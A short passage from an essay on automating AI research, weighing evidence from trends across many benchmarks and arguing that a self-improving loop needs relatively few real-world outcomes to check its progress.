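Another reply is to rely on the trend across many benchmarks. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, does this while granting that every benchmark has its own flaws. This is reasonable if the flaws are unrelated, since a system is unlikely to benefit from all of them at once. The trend is weaker evidence if developers select their systems on the same benchmarks, or if the benchmarks all leave out the same thing. For example, even a hundred tests that can be scored instantly reveal little about a skill whose results take years to appear.

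The strongest reply to Reed may be that a loop needs far less real-world data to check its progress than to learn from scratch. About 1,200 independent outcomes per version are enough to detect a gain of 5 percentage points near a 50% success rate. A mostly isolated loop could practise on its own tasks, occasionally test a version in the real world, and correct its score when the results disagree with it. Reed's argument would then be about speed, which depends on the field. A widely used programming assistant might collect 1,200 outcomes in an hour, but a loop that designs cancer treatments could wait years for each audit.
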